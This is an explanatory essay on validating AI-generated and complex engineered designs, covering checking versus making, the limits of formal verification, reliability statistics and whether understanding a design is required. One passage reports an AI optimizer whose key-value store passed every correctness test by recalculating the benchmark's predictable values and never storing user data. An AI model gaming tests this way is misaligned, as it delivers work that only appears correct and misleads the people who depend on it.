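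Wentworth answered that sending work back doesn't help when a bad design looks good. Reviewing papers seems easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake. Christiano thought that a meaningful chance of catching a problem was enough for delegating work to AI, and that other AI systems could help find problems. Finding a security hole in a large program may be very hard, but whoever finds one can prove it exists by breaking in. Another participant objected that people could fix every reported hole and still not know whether any remained.

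Wentworth returned to the subject in 2024 in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, using household goods as examples. Wentworth expects that close research into almost any of them would reveal faults that the buyer hadn't noticed but would gladly have paid to avoid. Even a mathematical proof that a particular fridge was the best choice wouldn't settle which one to buy, because buyers don't understand their own values well enough to tell whether the proof describes those values correctly. These examples are good evidence that checking is hard, but not that it is harder than making, since most people who can't judge a fridge would do even worse at building one.

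Much of the disagreement comes from what each side means by "checking". Christiano means judging a particular piece of work, with help from critics and the right to reject anything unclear. Wentworth includes discovering every property that matters, even those the customer has never thought about. For the footbridge, Christiano is clearly right about the load limit, since testing it is much easier than designing a lattice. Once someone mentions walking sticks, anyone with a ruler can also check the size of the holes. Wentworth worries that nobody will mention them. An AI critic might, but only if it knows about pedestrians, so a team of only restricted AI systems would probably miss the problem too.

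### Dickson's objections to formal verification

The proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro avoids part of this dispute, because a machine checks the proofs. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that a proof applies to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to make sure that the software on the Perseverance Mars lander would not fail because of bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing. Dickson cites estimates that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

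Tegmark and Omohundro also want DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make anything dangerous. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would mean simulating years in the life of a human body, with its 36 trillion cells. One of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Even with a valid proof, a machine's owner would have to inspect the machine closely to know that it was the one described in the proof.

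Omohundro replied in the discussion below *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a DNA synthesis machine wouldn't have to work out which sequences are harmful. It could refuse any sequence without a regulator's digital signature, and its designers would only have to prove that it always refused unsigned sequences. This is far easier to prove and answers Dickson's point about simulating bodies, but it leaves the regulator to judge harm.

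For physical designs, Omohundro gave the example of bridges. Engineers already have detailed rules for building bridges that last. An AI could design a bridge and prove that it follows the rules, and anyone could check the proof without trusting the AI or an expert. Another commenter objected that the rules work because engineers want their bridges to stand, and that someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could search for a design that followed every rule and still fell down. Omohundro agreed that today's rules probably wouldn't withstand a powerful adversary, and called for proofs that cover every attack available to a specified class of adversaries. But a design can exploit gaps in the rules without any hostile intent, as the footbridge panel did because the engineers asked for low weight.

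The participants also discussed the container ship that lost power and destroyed Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge in 2024. One of them pointed out that power sources never fail on a circuit diagram, so a proof based on the diagram would be easy but useless, and that a proof from basic physics would be impossible. Omohundro replied that proofs can't prevent physical failures but can limit their probability and the damage they cause. Such limits would be valuable, though they can be no more accurate than the measured failure rates used to calculate them.

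Tegmark and Omohundro also use Gödel's completeness theorem to argue for requiring proofs. The theorem implies that if a statement holds in every situation that a set of axioms allows, it can be proved from those axioms. So if a system cannot be proved safe, the axioms allow some way to make it unsafe, and a powerful AI may find it. The weakness of this argument is that the axioms include assumptions about the environment, which may be false.

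Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour has fundamental as well as practical limits. Young also shows that even simple forms of self-verification are NP-complete. NP-completeness doesn't rule out useful proofs, since Reluplex proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks although the general problem it addressed is also NP-complete.

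The two sides agree more on what to do next. Dickson wants formal verification for the code that runs power plants and water treatment works. In 2024, Omohundro described the main aim as protecting infrastructure against attacks by AI, a narrower goal than the paper's vision of AGI made entirely of proved code. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds also welcomes using AI to produce verified software, but rejects it as a substitute for other work on AI safety, partly because it couldn't compete with generally capable AI.

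## Whether validation requires understanding the design

How much a check can establish depends partly on what the people checking know. They need to know what the product is for and have evidence of how it behaves. Engineers and philosophers disagree about whether anyone must also know how the parts of the design produce that behaviour.

### Arguments for understanding the mechanism

Tests cover only some conditions, and anyone who relies on the product in other conditions needs a reason to expect it to behave the same way. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, contrast software with other kinds of engineering. If a beam holds 40 tonnes, an engineer can infer that it will hold 30, because the effects of load vary smoothly. Software tends to fail on a particular combination of events, so passing a hard test doesn't imply passing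 an easier one.

Thompson's evolved circuit supports this argument, since it scored perfectly in one corner of a chip but not in another. Princeton's tiled radio components are a counterexample, because general circuit theory justifies relying on their measured behaviour even if nobody can explain the pattern of tiles. So extrapolation needs a reason, but that reason can be a proof or a theory about a whole class of designs rather than an explanation of the particular design.

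Hazard analysis seems to require more understanding of the design. Littlewood and Strigini write that engineers have to understand a computer's internal operation to find out how it affects the safety of a factory, because they need the probability of each way the computer could fail. A fire alarm can fail by staying silent during a fire or by ringing when there is none, and the consequences are very different. The dangerous kind of failure may never occur in a trial. But engineers can sometimes limit the harm without listing the possible failures, as with the monitor that keeps a drone inside its permitted area.

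Seeing how a design works can also reveal a need that nobody wrote down. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI optimizer that had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that keeps each value under a name. The new version was about six times as fast and passed every correctness test. But because the benchmark generated its values by a predictable rule, the program stored only the starting number and recalculated the values when asked. Nobody had stated that a store must keep the values its users supply, and Krentsel and colleagues admit they hadn't thought of it. Anyone who read how the program worked would have objected.

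However, unpredictable test values would probably have exposed the trick from outside. People also often discover what they want by watching a product behave. A manager may not realise that large refunds need human approval until an AI agent pays out its first four-figure one. The confusing reversals in the first version of ACAS X were found in simulated encounters, without anyone reading the table.

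Products also change after approval. In *Programming as Theory Building*, the computer scientist Naur (1985) argues that a programming team's main product is its own knowledge of the program, which he calls a theory, and that the code and documents are secondary. Programmers who have the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the outside world, justify its design, and see how best to fit in a new demand.

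Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. A second group of programmers wanted to extend it to handle a slightly larger language. They had the full code, its documentation and written discussions of the design, but several of their proposals ignored features the compiler already had and added patches that would have destroyed its simplicity. The original programmers spotted these problems instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over without their guidance, and after about ten years the additions had made the original structure ineffective.

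Naur held that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, although it may go on producing useful results. His argument is therefore much more about keeping a product valid through changes than about validating it once. It fits ACAS X, whose developers knew which cost to raise when they wanted fewer reversals. It fits the ST5 antenna less well, because the team evolved a replacement without explaining the bends in the old one. Naur also recommended discarding a dead program and solving the problem from scratch. AI makes this much cheaper than it was in 1985, though the new design needs its own validation.

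Naur's most radical claim is that nobody can write the theory down. In a commentary, Miller notes that even sympathetic readers, including the computer scientist Donald Knuth, tend to reject this claim. The chip researchers Lee and colleagues want companies to record their engineers' unwritten knowledge in a form that AI can use, which would be futile if Naur were entirely right. The compiler example suggests a more moderate conclusion, because occasional advice from people who had the theory was enough where good documents were not.

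### Arguments against

The standard definitions of validation call for evidence that a product serves its users in real conditions, but don't mention how the product works. Coast Guard personnel could judge whether a device was portable without knowing what was inside it. But evidence from use covers only the conditions that have occurred. Thousands of flights had not revealed the danger in the A320's braking logic before the Warsaw crash.

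Philosophers have a more general version of this argument. Paul Humphreys calls a process *epistemically opaque* to people who don't know all the steps that matter for justifying its result. Large computer simulations are opaque to everyone, since nobody could follow so many steps. Durán and Formanek (2018) reply in *Grounds for Trust* that people can still be justified in believing the results if a reliable process produced them. They compare this to how mathematicians use methods such as induction to prove statements about all whole numbers, even though nobody can inspect every one.

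Durán and Formanek call their view *computational reliabilism* and name four sources of evidence that a process is reliable:

- verification and validation
- robustness analysis, which examines whether results hold up when the assumptions vary
- a history of successes and failures
- expert knowledge

Durán later extended the view to algorithms in general, as an alternative to justifying them by making their internal workings transparent.

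This is a good answer to the view that people must follow every step. It gives weaker support to validation without understanding, because the four sources include expert knowledge as well as validation itself. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* adds that people responsible for a system must assess whether it is trustworthy rather than assume its results are correct. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, objects that such accounts don't fit easily with how trust works among scientists. A track record was enough for aspirin, in London's example, but it is much less convincing for a scan-reading model that moves to a new hospital.

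No single person understands a large human-made system either. Durán and Formanek point out that programmers deliberately hide the details of one part from people working on another, and nobody reads the millions of gates in a chip's netlist. But a group can understand a system that no member fully understands. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) says this requires members with complementary knowledge who can find and combine it, examine disagreements, and renew their knowledge when people leave. Boeing's engineers knew the parts of MCAS, but the information was so scattered that regulators could not judge the whole. For some parts of a machine-generated design, there may be no specialist to ask.

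Zhu and colleagues warn that people can find a false explanation satisfying, as surgeons did with the rationale for radical mastectomy. Explanations therefore need testing, but they are still worth having, since researchers found the error about asthma in the pneumonia study by reading a simpler model.

### How far testing can go

Arithmetic settles part of this dispute. Suppose that a system fails at a constant average rate of p times per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−pT). To rule out a rate of p or worse with 95% confidence, testers need a failure-free run so long that a system that bad would have had only a 5% chance of achieving it:

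e^(−pT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20) ÷ p ≈ 3 ÷ p

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | One copy running nonstop | 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,300 hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 3 days |
| One in a million hours | 3 million | 340 years | 11 months |
| One in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 900 years |

The last row is the usual target for catastrophic failures in airliners. It is less extreme than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. An aircraft has many critical systems, so the chance that at least one of them fails is higher.

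In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined a target ten times as strict, a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a single copy to fail, or 114 years for the first failure among 10,000 copies running side by side.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what a tester should believe. Suppose a tester starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing. On their analysis, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%, and the chance of another 10,000 is about 9%.

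Repairing faults as they appear doesn't shorten the wait much. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, and the rest can take a very long time to cause one. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers need another long run to be confident that it worked.

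Prior evidence can help, but it has to be very strong. If testers can test for only 1,000 hours and want to end up expecting a million hours without failure, they have to begin by expecting nearly a million. Experience with similar products rarely justifies such a strong belief. If a development method has succeeded in all ten of its previous projects, the same kind of reasoning gives it an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding again, which leaves an 8% chance of failure even if the new project is like the old ones.

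Simulation can supply many more hours, especially for systems that rarely have to act. Butler and Finelli consider a system that receives one input a day. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing the system to their target would take about 1.3 years. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so its tests have no long idle periods to skip.

Computers have since become much faster, and EUROCONTROL simulated about thirty billion flight hours for ACAS Xa. A later review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), accepts that very long simulated tests are now feasible, but points out that confidence then depends on the test equipment and on the *oracle*, the procedure for deciding whether each output was correct.

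Suppose, for example, that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a simulator leaves out a condition that makes the real system fail once in 10,000 hours. The expected failure rate is then at least 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in ten million hours. This is a hundred times the aviation target, and running the same simulator for longer would not reduce it.

Data from real use avoid this problem, but most are collected after people have begun to depend on the product. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year. Engineers could confirm this because so many switches were in service, but a large outage then occurred in January 1990. A good record is also evidence only for the version and conditions that produced it.

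A track record can be enough for modest targets. A manufacturer could collect 30,000 hours of use from 100 devices in less than two weeks. Testing alone can't show that a system meets a target of one in a billion, and understanding the mechanism can't establish that figure either. Littlewood and Strigini find that good design practice, similar past products and proofs leave far too much uncertainty, even in combination. DO-178B, the predecessor of today's aircraft software standard, therefore set no numerical limit on software errors and relied on good practice. Littlewood and Strigini complain that this amounts to demanding a very low failure probability and then accepting insufficient evidence for it.

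The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for its highest safety level, though *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way. Littlewood and Strigini prefer to design the surrounding system so that less depends on the software. Under British nuclear guidelines, for example, designers could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

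### Partial understanding

Engineers can also combine a complex component with a simple one that they understand well. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains how a suitable architecture reduces the assessor's calculation to simple arithmetic. For example, a reactor might have two systems that can each shut it down. The complex one fails once in 10,000 demands. The other is so simple that it may have no faults, and assessors put the chance that it has any at 1 in 1,000. If the evidence for each figure is independent, they can multiply the two and claim at most one failure in ten million demands. This approach requires a very good understanding of the simple system, but doesn't require anyone to understand the complex one.

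*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) separates what a machine can check from what people have to judge. In one of its studies, an AI writes a program that generates the shape of a wing spar, the main beam inside a wing. A fixed procedure measures the shape and rejects it if it breaks the approved specification, so this step doesn't require trusting the AI. People then judge whether the spar is adequate in ways the specification doesn't cover.

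Thompson and Layzell could not fully explain their evolved circuit, but they understood enough to judge one kind of sudden failure very unlikely. Lee and colleagues suggest that chip designers need "minimally sufficient" mastery of each technical area, which means knowing why the constraints exist, noticing when an AI's output is physically impossible, and being able to write meaningful criteria for judging it. The researchers admit that this level is hard to define and will change as AI improves.

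### Designing for checking or for understanding

Engineers can require designs that are easier to check instead of accepting whatever a search produces. Johnson and Butler proposed this at NASA in *Design for Validation*, long before AI could write software. They wanted systems with few interacting components and simple patterns of failure, because proofs and reliability calculations would otherwise be impractical. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues that AI has made proofs and designs easier to produce but has not, by itself, made them easier to trust. On this view, people need machine verification to use designs as fast as AI produces them, so it is no longer an overhead.

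In the ideal case, engineers can rely on checks without understanding the mechanism. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. Its specification can list the correct answer for all 65,536 pairs of inputs, and engineers can check every one. But this establishes only that the sums are right. Someone still has to think of the further requirements needed for each of timing, power consumption and heat tolerance.

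Zhu and Lu proposed in 2026 that engineers make verifiability a design objective from the start. With Ding, they then proposed treating human understanding the same way. Engineers would specify who has to understand what, for what purpose, and how to tell whether they do. A materials scientist and a community representative may need different knowledge of the same technology.

Understanding a system need not delay work on it. In one hypothetical example, an AI repairs a service, and the repair goes into use once it passes verification. Meanwhile, an engineer reconstructs the fault and tries other repairs in a separate copy. This could preserve something like the theory Naur described for the next time the service has to change, and help people reconsider what they want from a system that already passes its checks. Zhu and colleagues have applied the approach only to hypothetical cases, so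 its benefits and drawbacks are unknown.

### Whether an AI could understand on people's behalf

If someone has to know how a design works, perhaps that could be an AI. This seems reasonable for predicting untested behaviour or listing possible failures, as long as people can test what the AI reports. For example, a simulation can confirm an explanation of a circuit whether a person or an AI wrote it. An AI might also answer Naur's argument by consistently making changes that fit a program's structure, a job he thought required a human team. It would still lack any knowledge that the original engineers never recorded, as Lee and colleagues warn.

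It is harder for an AI to replace people in judging the need. Krentsel and colleagues argue that adding AI reviewers gives little protection if they all work from the same requirements and assumptions, because they can all miss the same omission. An AI can do better by asking questions. Suppose a user deletes a file and an administrator later restores a backup. The requirements may not state whether the file should come back. An AI could notice this and explain the consequences of each choice, but Krentsel and colleagues think only people with authority over the product can decide.

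Knowing what people need is different from having the authority to decide it. A model trained on human writing might remind the footbridge's engineers about walking sticks, and even predict which deck panels pedestrians would accept. But it can match every judgement people have made so far and still be wrong about a new case.

Zhu and colleagues point out that delegating technical work to AI also doesn't settle who sets the goals or answers for the consequences. Krentsel and colleagues expect people to keep making the important decisions for the foreseeable future, but they warn that if AI handles all the routine cases, people will face only the rare and difficult ones, with little practice.
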